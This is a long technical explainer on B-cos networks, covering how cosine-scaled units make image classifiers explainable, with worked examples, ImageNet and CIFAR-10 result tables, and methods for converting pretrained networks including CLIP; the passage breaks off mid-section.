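Take the input (3, 4), which has length 5. The table shows the output for four weight vectors of length 1.

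| Weights | Cosine | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aligned vector gives an output of 5 for any B. Increasing B barely changes the output for the second vector, which is almost aligned, but reduces the output for the third from 3 to 0.65.

In a convolutional layer, the input x is the contents of the unit's window. The layer applies an ordinary convolution with the weights scaled to length 1, and divides each result by the length of x to get the cosine of the angle between x and the weights. It then multiplies the convolution's result by the cosine's absolute value raised to the power B − 1.

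When B is greater than 1, the unit is non-linear, so the network needs no ReLU. Böhle and colleagues trained a network of nine B-cos convolutions with B = 2 and no other non-linearity or normalisation between them. It reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a ResNet-20.

Other researchers had already built units around the cosine to improve accuracy. Böhle and colleagues credit three such papers and note that one of them, *Decoupled Networks* (Liu and colleagues, 2018), had tested an operation equivalent to the B-cos unit with B = 2. Their own contribution was to use the unit for explanation and to give evidence that it works in large classifiers.

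### Two layers as one weighted sum

A B-cos unit is dynamic linear. Its weights for a particular input are

w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ

The vector w(x) always points in the direction of ŵ, which changes only during training. The input affects only the length of w(x), which for B = 2 equals the absolute value of the cosine. In a dynamic alignment unit, by contrast, the direction could change with every image.

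Suppose the first layer of a small network has two units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and B = 2. For the input (3, 4), their outputs are 5 and 1.8. A second-layer unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) receives (5, 1.8) as its input:

1. The dot product is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 5.08.
2. The length of (5, 1.8) is about 5.314, so the cosine is 5.08 / 5.314 ≈ 0.956.
3. The output is 5.08 × 0.956 ≈ 4.86.

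To explain this output in terms of the original input, scale each weight vector by its unit's factor. The first-layer vectors become (0.6, 0.8) and 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). The second-layer vector becomes 0.956 × (0.8, 0.6) ≈ (0.765, 0.574). The combined weights are

0.765 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.574 × (0.6, 0) ≈ (0.803, 0.612)

and 0.803 × 3 + 0.612 × 4 ≈ 4.86, the same as before. The two inputs contribute about 2.41 and 2.45.

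With B = 1, the same network would have combined weights of (1.08, 0.64), whose cosine with the input is 0.92, compared with 0.96 for B = 2. The formula therefore brings the combined weights closer to the input even without training, because it scales down the vector that matches the input poorly.

In a real network, a program gets W(x) by holding all the scaling factors at their values for the image and running one backward pass. The explanation therefore doesn't show how changing an input would change the factors, a limit that CoDA-Nets share. For example, the unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4), and the second input contributes nothing to that sum. But if we set the second input to zero, the output rises to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. The second input therefore affects the output, even though its contribution to the sum is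 correctly given as zero.

### The argument for alignment

Böhle and colleagues expect training to make the weights resemble patterns in the images for the same reason as in CoDA-Nets. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, because ŵ has length 1 and the scaling factor is at most 1.
2. The output reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input.
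3. The output of a whole network is therefore also bounded, and reaches its bound only if every unit reaches its own.
4. The training loss falls as the logit of the correct class rises.
5. Training therefore turns the weights in every layer towards patterns that occur in images of the correct class.

A larger B should strengthen this pressure, since it reduces the output of poorly aligned units and leaves the maximum unchanged.

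The argument applies to each layer's own input, which for later layers is a list of features, not an image. The combined weights of a two-layer network apply to the pixels. They are a sum of the first layer's weight vectors, each multiplied by its scaling factor and by the weight the second layer gives to its unit. If the second layer is well aligned, it gives large weights to the units with large outputs, which are the units whose patterns match the image. W(x) then resembles the image because it is a sum of learned patterns in which the best matches have the most weight.

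W(x) can reproduce only patterns the network has learned. Those patterns also have to distinguish between classes, since a pattern that raised every logit equally wouldn't help identify the right class. We should therefore expect W(x) to resemble the parts of the image that matter for the class, which may include background that tends to appear with it.

### A distractor in two dimensions

Kindermans and colleagues showed that the best weights for a linear unit depend on what it has to ignore as well as what it has to detect. Böhle and colleagues used points in a plane to show how B changes this. In two versions of a task, a single unit had to separate a red cluster from grey points. The red cluster stayed in the same place, but the grey points moved.

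With B = 1, the best weight vectors for the two versions were very different. As B increased, they moved closer together, and at the highest value both pointed at the red cluster. Böhle and colleagues call such weights "angular prototypes", because the unit classifies a point as red if the point's direction is similar to the weights'.

A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose a target and a distractor are vectors of equal length, 60° apart, and we want the largest possible gap between the unit's responses to them. The best weight vector leans away from the target, on the side opposite the distractor, by the following angle:

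| B | Angle between the best weights and the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60° |
| 2 | 15° |
| 6 | about 1° |

If the weights point straight at the target, a unit with B = 1 responds half as strongly to the distractor as to the target. Turning the weights 30° away from the distractor eliminates the response to it and reduces the response to the target by only 13%. With B = 6, the response to the distractor is already below 2% of the response to the target, and the same turn would reduce the response to the target by 58%, so turning away is no longer worthwhile.

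At the usual setting of B = 2, the weights still point 15° away from the target, so the distractor affects them, though less than it would in a linear unit.

With B = 2 or 6, the unit can also produce an equally large gap by pointing almost directly away from the distractor. It then gives the distractor a large negative response and the target a small one. This separates the two, but the unit's weights describe the distractor, so the training loss has to favour positive evidence.

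### How far the argument goes

The argument shows which way training pushes the weights, but it doesn't prove that they end up aligned with the input. One reason is that the network can't come close to its upper bound. In a fully connected network, reaching the bound for a given image would require the weights of every first-layer unit to point in the direction of that image or exactly opposite to it. All the units would then detect the same thing, and the network would be useless for any other image.

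The loss also flattens out, so once the correct class has a probability of 99.9%, better alignment barely lowers the loss further. The alignment needed to reach that probability depends on how the network's outputs are scaled, and Böhle and colleagues had to scale them to make training work at all. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions (a 3-by-3 window of 256 feature maps) typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Setting B = 2 squares that value, so without scaling the signal soon faded in deep networks.

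To counter this, they multiplied the output of every layer by a constant. For ResNets, the constant was 100 divided by the square root of the unit's number of inputs, or about 2.1 for a unit with 2,304 inputs. They also divided the final logits by a constant T. They chose these constants by experiment to get good accuracy and stable training. If the constants make the logits large enough, the network can be confident without aligning its weights well, so the pressure to align depends on these constants as well as on B.

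Most of the 2023 networks of Böhle and colleagues include normalisation layers, which weakens the first premise further. A normalisation layer divides its inputs by their standard deviation. If every weight vector in the preceding layer were ten times as long, the standard deviation would also be ten times as large, and the two changes would cancel. Fixing the weight vectors at length 1 therefore has no effect on the normalisation layer's output. That layer also multiplies the normalised values by a learned scale, which can make the signal larger without improving alignment.

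Normalisation doesn't remove the effect of B. With B = 1, a unit responds three times as strongly to an input with a cosine of 0.9 as to one of the same length with a cosine of 0.3. With B = 2, it responds nine times as strongly, and dividing both outputs by the same number doesn't change that ratio. In normalised networks, this relative advantage for well-matched inputs probably matters more than the upper bound.

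Some later papers state the conclusion more strongly than the formula allows. According to *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), if B is much larger than 1 and a unit's output is far from zero, the weights must be almost perfectly aligned with the input. But a long input can produce a substantial output even when the weights are poorly aligned with it. With B = 2, an input of length 100 and a cosine of 0.3 give an output of 9. The output indicates close alignment only if it is large relative to the input's length. Even then, B = 2 allows fairly loose alignment, since a unit whose weights are 45° away from the input still gives half the maximum output for an input of that length.

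Groß and colleagues write that the entries of W(x) quantify the alignment between weights and input. For a single unit this is true in a precise sense, since the scaling factor is a power of the cosine of the angle between them. In a deep network, each entry sums products of weights and scaling factors along many paths, so we can't read a cosine from it.

### Does a larger B make the weights easier to read?

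Because the argument has these gaps, the case for alignment depends on evidence from trained networks. Böhle and colleagues trained versions of their nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with B between 1 and 2.5. They built each neuron from two B-cos units and passed on only the larger output, so that the network would be non-linear even at B = 1. The B = 1 version is therefore comparable to an ordinary network without biases.

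As B increased, the weights for classes such as "horse" and "car" looked increasingly like the animal or vehicle in the image. The contribution maps also located the right image in a grid more accurately. Classification accuracy peaked at 93.8% for B = 1.25 and fell to 92.4% for B = 2.5.

This is good evidence that the unit works as intended, because the architecture is the same throughout. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, since Böhle and colleagues also adjusted the scaling constants for each value of B. They judged alignment from the pictures and the grid test and didn't report the cosines.

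Readable weights may also arise without the B-cos unit. Böhle and colleagues mention that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, also promotes alignment. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) find recognisable patterns even in ordinary pretrained networks.

The noise in W(x) may come largely from ReLU's abrupt switching between on and off. One method leaves the network's predictions unchanged but replaces the hard switches with gradual ones when working backwards from the logit to the pixels. On ResNet-50, VGG and a vision transformer, using this method in place of the gradient improved explanation quality in 46 of 60 comparisons. Changing photographs step by step in the direction the method gave for "ostrich" made necks, eyes and beaks appear in pictures that had contained no ostrich.

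Ordinary networks thus seem to contain more readable structure than their gradients show. But softening the switches produces weights the network didn't use, and their contributions may not add up to the logit. A B-cos network has to be trained differently, but its readable weights are exactly the ones it used.

### A loss that rewards positive evidence

Most image classifiers are trained with a softmax loss, which depends only on the differences between logits. A network can therefore reduce the loss by lowering the logits of the wrong classes instead of raising the logit of the correct one. The argument for alignment, however, depends on a loss that rewards a large logit for the correct class.

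Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The probability for class c is

p_c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = f_c(x)/T + b

Here f_c(x) is the logit, T is the scaling constant and b is a fixed bias. The loss is −log p_c for the correct class, plus −log(1 − p_c) for each other class. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the correct class's term falls only if that class's logit rises.

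The terms for the wrong classes create a difficulty, because they fall as the logits of those classes become more negative. A network could then learn to recognise a goldfinch by collecting evidence against the other 999 classes. The fixed bias reduces this incentive. For C classes, Böhle and colleagues set it to

b = log(1/(C − 1))

which is about −6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If all the logits are zero, every class gets a probability of 1/1,000. That is already nearly right for a wrong class, whose loss is only 0.001, but the loss for the correct class is 6.9. To give the correct class a probability of 99%, the network has to raise f_c(x)/T to about 11.5. The 2022 ImageNet networks had a slightly different bias, which gave each class a starting probability of 1%.

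This bias is the same for every class and every image, so it can't change which class has the highest score, and the logit itself is still exactly W(x)x. It therefore doesn't undermine the explanation as biases inside a network do.

### Encoding colour as a direction

B-cos networks represent each pixel by six numbers, as CoDA-Nets do:

[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides letting dark pixels contribute to a logit, the extra three numbers make it possible to recover colours from the weights.

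Alignment pressure affects the direction of the weights but not their length, so a colour can be recovered only if its direction identifies it. Red, green and blue values alone don't guarantee this, because bright red, (1, 0, 0), and a nearly black pixel, such as (0.001, 0, 0), point in exactly the same direction. Appending one minus each value turns them into (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1), which are about 48° apart.

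Böhle and colleagues point out that the six numbers always add up to 3, so dark and bright pixels carry the same amount of signal. The vectors still differ somewhat in length, from 1.22 for medium grey to 1.73 for black, white and fully saturated colours. The length of the input limits a unit's output, so this limit is slightly lower for grey regions.

### Drawing the explanation

There are two ways to display a B-cos explanation. For measurements, Böhle and colleagues use contribution maps, which have one positive or negative number per pixel. For the coloured pictures that B-cos networks are best known for, they draw the weights themselves:

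1. Take the row of W(x) for the class, which has six weights per pixel.
2. Keep only the pixels with a positive total contribution to the logit.
3. Within each colour pair, such as r and 1 − r, divide both weights by their sum. If the weights are 0.03 and 0.01, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and the pixel gets a red value of 0.75. Do the same for green and blue.
4. Make each pixel more opaque the longer its weight vector is. Pixels at or above the 99.9th percentile of length are fully opaque, which in a 224-by-224 image is about 50 pixels.

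The result often looks like a cut-out of the object on a blank background. The colours come from the weights, not the photograph, so a goldfinch appears yellow only if the weights at those pixels favour yellow. The background is blank partly because the second step removes every pixel that counts against the class. The picture therefore can't show evidence against the class, whereas the contribution map can.

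An explanation can closely resemble the photograph and still be uninformative. The empty explanation described earlier, in which the weights are just a multiple of the image, would produce a perfect likeness for any classifier. B-cos networks can't produce explanations this way because each unit has one fixed weight vector for all images. The network has to build every explanation from the same set of learned patterns, and which patterns appear depends on the class being explained.

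### When the edge of the image became the evidence

Even with the fixed bias, some networks with normalisation layers relied more on negative evidence, especially when there were many classes, as on ImageNet. These networks used the image's edges to raise every logit and the object to lower the wrong classes' logits.

Suppose the top edge of a goldfinch photograph adds 20 to all 1,000 logits, while the bird adds nothing to the "goldfinch" logit and subtracts 30 from every other. The logits are then 20 for "goldfinch" and −10 for the rest, so the network classifies the photograph correctly and with very high confidence. But the explanation for "goldfinch" shows only a bright strip along the top of the picture, and would show the same strip for a photograph of a truck.

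The explanation is exact but hard to read because the information about the bird is spread over the maps of the other 999 classes. Subtracting the average map over all classes, as described earlier, reduces the edge's contribution to 0 and raises the bird's to almost 30.

Zero padding probably makes the image's border easy to detect, because the six numbers for a real pixel always add up to 3, while those for a padded position add up to 0.

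Böhle and colleagues suspected that the loss was the cause. When all the logits are zero, the 999 wrong classes together still add about 1 to the loss, and the network can remove this only by making their logits negative. For ImageNet, they therefore changed the training target for the wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes (1,000). The loss for a wrong class is then lowest when its probability is 1/1,000, which corresponds to a logit of zero because of the fixed bias, so making the logit negative increases the loss.

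The new target doesn't rule out the old strategy, because an edge that adds 20 to every class and a bird that subtracts 20 from the wrong ones would still leave the wrong classes at zero. But negative logits no longer help the network, and the simplest way to reach zero is to have no contributions. In practice, a B-cos ResNet-18 trained with the new targets drew its positive evidence from the objects, and its explanations highlighted them without any correction.

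## B-cos versions of standard networks and what they cost

B-cos units can replace the linear units of an existing network, but modern networks also have other parts, some of which add biases. In 2022 Böhle and colleagues built ImageNet versions of four standard networks without these other parts, leaving out batch normalisation, ReLU and max pooling. Each neuron passed on the larger of two B-cos outputs. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.6% for VGG-11 and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points for the other three. One of those three, DenseNet-121, regained its lost accuracy when trained for twice as long with a better schedule.

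The 2023 versions keep normalisation and attention, because normalisation makes deep networks much easier to train and a transformer can't work without attention. The explanation remains exact only if each layer amounts to a weighted sum of its inputs.

### Normalisation without constants

A normalisation layer computes

output = γ × (x − m) / s + β

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a group of activations, and γ and β are learned numbers. Böhle and colleagues treat γ/s as a weight that depends on the image, like the scaling factor in a B-cos unit. Subtracting m is also harmless if the layer computes m from the current image, because a mean is itself a weighted sum.

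For a group of two activations, 1 and 5, with γ = 1, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the second output is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. This equals −0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 5, a weighted sum of the activations with no added constant.

The constant β has no such form, so B-cos networks drop it. Batch normalisation introduces another constant at test time, when it replaces the current batch's mean m with an average stored during training. If the stored mean were 2.5, the second output would be (5 − 2.5)/2 = 2.5 − 1.25, and the −1.25 wouldn't come from any pixel in the input image. B-cos networks therefore skip the mean subtraction in batch normalisation.

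Böhle and colleagues reorder the final layers so that the network classifies at every position first and then averages the logits. The order matters because the result of a B-cos classifier, unlike that of the linear classifier in a ResNet or BagNet, depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. Classifying first makes it easier to run the networks on images of different sizes.

### Attention and positional embeddings

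In a vision transformer, each attention layer receives a list of numbers x_j for every image patch j and computes

output_i = Σ_j a_ij V x_j

V is a learned matrix. The layer computes the attention weights a_ij by comparing patch i with every patch j, using two other learned matrices, Q and K. The weights are positive and add up to 1 for each patch i. Given these weights, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so attention is already dynamic linear.

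If a patch gives attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two patches whose values are 5 and 20, its output is 6.5, with 4.5 coming from the first patch and 2 from the second. The explanation treats these weights as fixed. Suppose a patch of striped fur attends strongly to an eye because the two match in some way. The heatmap includes what the eye's pixels contributed through their values, but not the fur's role in directing attention to the eye.

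In the attention layers, Böhle and colleagues got the best results by leaving Q, K and V as ordinary linear operations and using B-cos units only for the projection that combines the layer's outputs. A transformer's other layers have direct counterparts in convolutional networks, so the researchers converted them in the same way.

Attention ignores the order of the patches. To tell the network where each patch lies, transformers add a learned vector to it, called a positional embedding. If X stands for all the patches and E for all the embeddings, the network computes

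W(X + E) (X + E) = W(X + E) X + W(X + E) E

The heatmap shows only the part with X. E comes from a stored table, so the part with E belongs to no pixel. That part varies from image to image because W depends on the image, as the bias term of a ReLU network does. The heatmaps of B-cos transformers are therefore not fully complete. Böhle and colleagues found that the embeddings didn't make the explanations worse, but they judged this by the quality of the maps, and a map can look convincing without adding up to the logit. They leave the design of a transformer without such terms to future work.

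### The grid pointing game

To compare heatmaps from different methods and networks, Böhle and colleagues use the grid pointing game. They join nine images of different classes into a 3-by-3 grid, feed the grid to the network, and compute a heatmap for each of the nine classes. The localisation score for a class is

(positive attribution in the correct cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

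If a heatmap for "goldfinch" has positive attribution totaling 6 on the goldfinch image and 2 on the other images, and −10 on a truck, the score is 6/8 = 75%, because negative attribution doesn't count. A map that spread positive attribution evenly across the nine images would score 1/9, or 11%.

The test uses 500 grids made from images that the network classifies correctly and most confidently, so it measures performance under favourable conditions. Before scoring, Böhle and colleagues smooth most of the maps over 15-by-15 pixels, which lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel.

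The game relies on a network treating each cell much as it would treat the same image alone. That is reasonable for a convolutional network, but in a transformer every patch can attend to every other. For transformers, Böhle and colleagues therefore use 2-by-2 grids and move a window the size of one image across them in half-image steps. Four of the nine windows contain a single image, so the network can't mix evidence from different images in those windows. Chance is 25% in this version, and its scores aren't comparable with those for 3-by-3 grids.

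The score can also differ between classifiers that make identical predictions. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) compared two linear classifiers on top of the same frozen network. The second was the first with one fixed vector added to the weights of every class. This shifts all of an image's logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But heatmaps from a post-hoc method scored 65.7% for one classifier and 11.9% for the other.

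Training with a softmax loss can't favour either version, but training with the binary cross-entropy loss used for B-cos networks can. Gairola and colleagues found that switching to binary cross-entropy improved localisation across several kinds of network and explanation method, even when they retrained only the last layer. Ordinary networks are usually trained with a softmax loss, so some of the difference in localisation between them and B-cos networks may come from the loss. Varying B while keeping the loss the same is a cleaner test.

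### The effect of B on CIFAR-10

Böhle and colleagues did this with the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, whose localisation improved as B increased. The table gives its accuracy at each value of B.

| B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

Up to B = 1.75, localisation improved with essentially no loss of accuracy, and at B = 2 the network was still about as accurate as a ResNet-56, which reaches 93.0%. Above B = 2, the loss of accuracy grew.

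### Convolutional networks on ImageNet

The table shows results for B-cos networks after standard training for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), or 100 for ResNeXt-50. The third column gives the difference from the published accuracy of the ordinary network. The fourth gives the difference from the accuracy of an ordinary network that Böhle and colleagues trained without biases.

| B-cos network | Accuracy | Against ordinary network | Against bias-free network | Localisation |
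|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | −1.4 | −0.6 | 85.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.7% | −1.1 | +0.3 | 86.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | +2.4 | 90.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.3% | −1.1 | +6.2 | 91.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6% | −1.7 | +3.2 | 91.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | +0.2 | 92.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 76.6% | −0.5 | +5.2 | 93.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | −2.0 | +0.6 | 91.2% |

Böhle and colleagues regard the bias-free comparison as fairer because B-cos networks also have no biases. It suggests that the small losses come from removing biases rather than from the cosine. The large positive numbers are weak evidence for this, because some of these runs may have gone badly: the bias-free ResNet-101 did worse than the deeper ResNet-152. Networks like ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are better evidence, since their bias-free versions trained well and the B-cos versions matched them.

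For a practical task, however, one can choose a network with biases, so the more useful figure is the difference from the ordinary version, which is 0.2 to 2.0 points.

The gain in localisation is far larger. The model-inherent contribution map for the B-cos ResNet-50 scores 90.2%. Integrated Gradients scores about 57% on the same network and about 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50. Most post-hoc methods do better on B-cos networks than on ordinary ones. Grad-CAM also scores well, though its maps are much coarser.

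When Böhle and colleagues kept only the 2.5% of pixels with the largest contributions, the scores rose further. The attribution on the wrong images therefore consists mostly of small contributions. These may well be real, since a patch of another photograph can contain weak evidence for the class, and an accurate map would then score lower in the game.

Longer training produces more accurate networks. Böhle and colleagues trained four networks for 600 epochs and altered the training images more heavily, for instance by blending two images or pasting part of one into another.

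| B-cos network, long training | Accuracy | Against ordinary network | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | −1.4 | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 79.7% | −4.4 | 81.4% |

ResNet-50 gained 3.6 points of accuracy over the shorter run but lost 4 points of localisation, and ResNet-152 lost 6 points of localisation. The recipe changes many things at once, so it's hard to know which of them caused the loss in localisation.

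The ConvNeXt networks did worst on both measures. Their designers had tuned the architecture and training recipe together, and Böhle and colleagues expect that similar tuning for B-cos units would recover much of the loss. That may be right, but most people will want to convert an architecture tuned for ordinary units, so they could see a similar 5-point loss. The best B-cos result here, 80.2%, is 4 points below the 84.2% that the ordinary ViT-5-Base reaches with the same training images.

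### Vision transformers on ImageNet

How much accuracy B-cos transformers lose relative to ordinary ones depends heavily on their size. The table covers four standard sizes and four versions that apply four convolutional layers to the image before the first attention layer. All of them, and the ordinary networks in the comparison, were trained for 90 epochs.

| B-cos transformer | Accuracy | Against ordinary network | Localisation |
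|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% |
| ViT-Small | 69.2% | −5.2 | 72.1% |
| ViT-Base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% |
| ViT-Large | 75.1% | −0.7 | 74.0% |
| ViT-Tiny with convolutions | 67.3% | −5.3 | 86.8% |
| ViT-Small with convolutions | 74.5% | −1.2 | 87.4% |
| ViT-Base with convolutions | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% |
| ViT-Large with convolutions | 77.8% | −0.1 | 87.3% |

The four convolutional layers raise localisation by 12 to 17 points and make the explanations less patchy. The explanations also changed less when Böhle and colleagues shifted an image diagonally by up to 4 pixels. The researchers suggest that the first attention layers mix together raw patches that merely look alike, and that the convolutions prevent this by giving attention more meaningful features to compare.

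Attention weights explain these networks' decisions poorly. Attention rollout, a common method that multiplies the attention weights of all the layers, scores 25%, which is exactly chance. It produces the same map for every class, so it can't highlight different cells for different classes.

### Time and memory

A B-cos layer needs more computation than an ordinary one because it rescales both its weights and its outputs. In 2022 Böhle and colleagues found that this increased training and inference time by up to 60% compared with ordinary networks of the same size. They expected optimised code to reduce the increase considerably.

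Converting a standard network to a B-cos network hardly changes the number of weights if each neuron has a single B-cos unit. Using six input channels instead of three adds about 9,400 weights to the first layer of ResNet-50. The 2022 networks took the larger of two B-cos outputs for each neuron, which roughly doubles the weights of a layer.

Training takes more memory than the weights alone, because the program also stores intermediate results for the backward pass. Böhle and colleagues had to halve the batch size to fit their largest transformers into memory. Large ordinary transformers also need a lot of memory, so the smaller batch size doesn't measure how much the B-cos units add.

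Explanations, on the other hand, are cheap, because each takes only one backward pass.

### Converting a trained network

Until 2024, the main drawback of a B-cos network was having to train it from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed how to start from an ordinary trained network instead. Their method rewrites the network as a B-cos network with exactly the same outputs, changes the two properties that interfere with good explanations, and then fine-tunes the result.

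With B = 1 the scaling factor is 1, so a B-cos unit with unnormalised weights is an ordinary linear unit. The network can keep ReLU, because max(0, w · x) is the larger of the outputs of two B-cos units, one of which has all its weights set to zero. Transformers use a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can also be written as part of W(x)x.

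The first layer needs a small trick, because it expects three colour values per pixel and B-cos networks use six. Ordinary networks normalise each colour value r to r′ = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the training data. The same step turns 1 − r into −r′. If the original weight for red is w, the converted network uses w/2 for r and −w/2 for 1 − r:

(w/2) × r′ + (−w/2) × (−r′) = w × r′

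The sum is the same as before, and the explanation can now appear in colour. But keeping the normalisation turns a pixel of exactly average colour into six zeros, so the pixel can't contribute to the logit.

At this point the network is no easier to explain than before. Arya and colleagues then set B to 2, set all biases to zero, and fine-tuned for 90 epochs. They also tried alternatives such as raising B gradually, learning it, or shrinking the biases over time. Some of these gave slightly better localisation, but changing B and the biases at once worked nearly as well and lets the user stop fine-tuning early.

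The fine-tuning of three networks was repeated with different values of B to extend the CIFAR-10 experiment to ImageNet. The table shows the localisation scores.

| B | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8% | 45.8% | 30.4% |
| 1.25 | 68.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 1.5 | 84.2% | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| 1.75 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |

Accuracy varied by less than a point within each column and was never best at B = 1. The comparison across values of B is the strongest evidence that the B-cos unit itself improves localisation, since the architecture, data and starting weights stay the same. Most of the improvement in localisation is already present at B = 1.5.

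### What the biases and other details do

Removing the biases seemed just as important at first. In Arya and colleagues' main test, a converted ResNet-18 scored 87.6% on localisation without biases and 47.2% with them. Its accuracy was also slightly higher without them (71.5% against 71.2%).

The effect is much smaller in other networks:

| Converted network | Localisation with biases | Localisation without biases |
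|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50, standard weights | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 88.5% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 86.9% | 91.2% |

(These are single runs, so the ResNet-18 figures differ slightly from the averages above.) A ResNet-50 localises equally well with or without biases, but its contributions add up exactly to the logit only without them, which is the reason to remove them. A high score in the pointing game therefore doesn't guarantee that the map accounts for the whole output.

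Other seemingly minor design choices made ResNet-18's explanations much worse but barely changed its accuracy, so a developer who measured only accuracy could easily have missed the damage. When Arya and colleagues let batch normalisation subtract its stored mean again, accuracy fell by half a point, but localisation fell from 86.8% to 28.8%. Averaging the features before classifying them, as an ordinary ResNet does, left accuracy unchanged but reduced localisation to 63.8%.

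Removing the fixed bias on the logits raised localisation by about 5 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7. This fits less well with the theory, in which the bias encourages positive evidence for the correct class. The result comes from a single run on one network, so it may not hold in general.

### Accuracy after conversion

The table compares four versions of each network on ImageNet. "Trained further" means the ordinary network went through the same 90 epochs of fine-tuning as the converted one. The last column shows how many times faster the converted network reached the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 epochs.

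| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, trained further | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, standard weights | 76.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0 |
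| ViT-Small | 74.4% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 9.0 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 1.6 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 1.4 |
| ViT-Tiny with convolutions | 72.6% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 72.3% | 9.0 |
| ViT-Small with convolutions | 75.7% | 76.9% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 2.8 |
| ViT-Base with convolutions | 76.8% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 76.7% | – |
| ViT-Large with convolutions | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.8% | 77.1% | – |

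On average, the converted networks are 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and their localisation is about as good. The average speed-up is 5.2-fold, but this covers only the ten networks that matched their counterparts trained from scratch, and so excludes the two largest transformers with convolutions. It also leaves out the time spent training the original network, which is reasonable if pretrained weights are already available.

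Five of the twelve converted networks beat the ordinary networks they started from. Most of the ordinary networks also improved with further training, so the B-cos units shouldn't be credited with these gains. Compared with the ordinary networks after further training, the converted convolutional networks are within about half a point, while the smallest transformers are 2.5 to 2.8 points behind. This comparison gives the best estimate of how the conversion itself affects accuracy, since both versions had the same starting weights and the same amount of training.

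In the table, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with stronger weights falls from 80.9% to 77.3% when it is converted. Most of that drop seems to come from the fine-tuning, since the ordinary network falls to 77.7% after the same fine-tuning. The original weights came from a longer and more elaborate training run, and 90 epochs of simpler training seem to undo much of the advantage. The B-cos ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch with the long recipe reached 79.5%, so a user who wants the most accurate B-cos ResNet-50 and has the compute for 600 epochs would do better to train it that way.

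Good starting weights still help. Arya and colleagues' converted ResNet-50 architecture reached 72.7% when they started it from random weights and 77.0% when they started it from weights learned by DINO, a self-supervised method.

The transformers could probably score higher than they do in the table. For simplicity, Arya and colleagues left the weight vectors at their original lengths in every converted network. When they scaled the vectors to length 1 in six of the transformers, the converted ViT-Base reached 76.9% and the version with convolutions reached 78.3%, both higher than the ordinary networks after further training. Only the smallest transformer, ViT-Tiny, did worse, at 68.5%.

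### A converted CLIP

Conversion is most attractive for networks that few people could afford to retrain. Arya and colleagues tested it on a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50. CLIP turns an image and a text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar the two embeddings are. It can therefore classify images without being trained on the classes (zero-shot classification), by choosing the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

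Arya and colleagues converted the image encoder and left the text encoder unchanged. They trained the converted encoder to reproduce the original encoder's embeddings, which requires images but no labels. They trained one version on ImageNet images and another on CC3M, a set of about three million web images. For comparison, they fitted a linear layer that maps the features of an already trained B-cos ResNet-50 to CLIP embeddings, an approach called Text2Concept.

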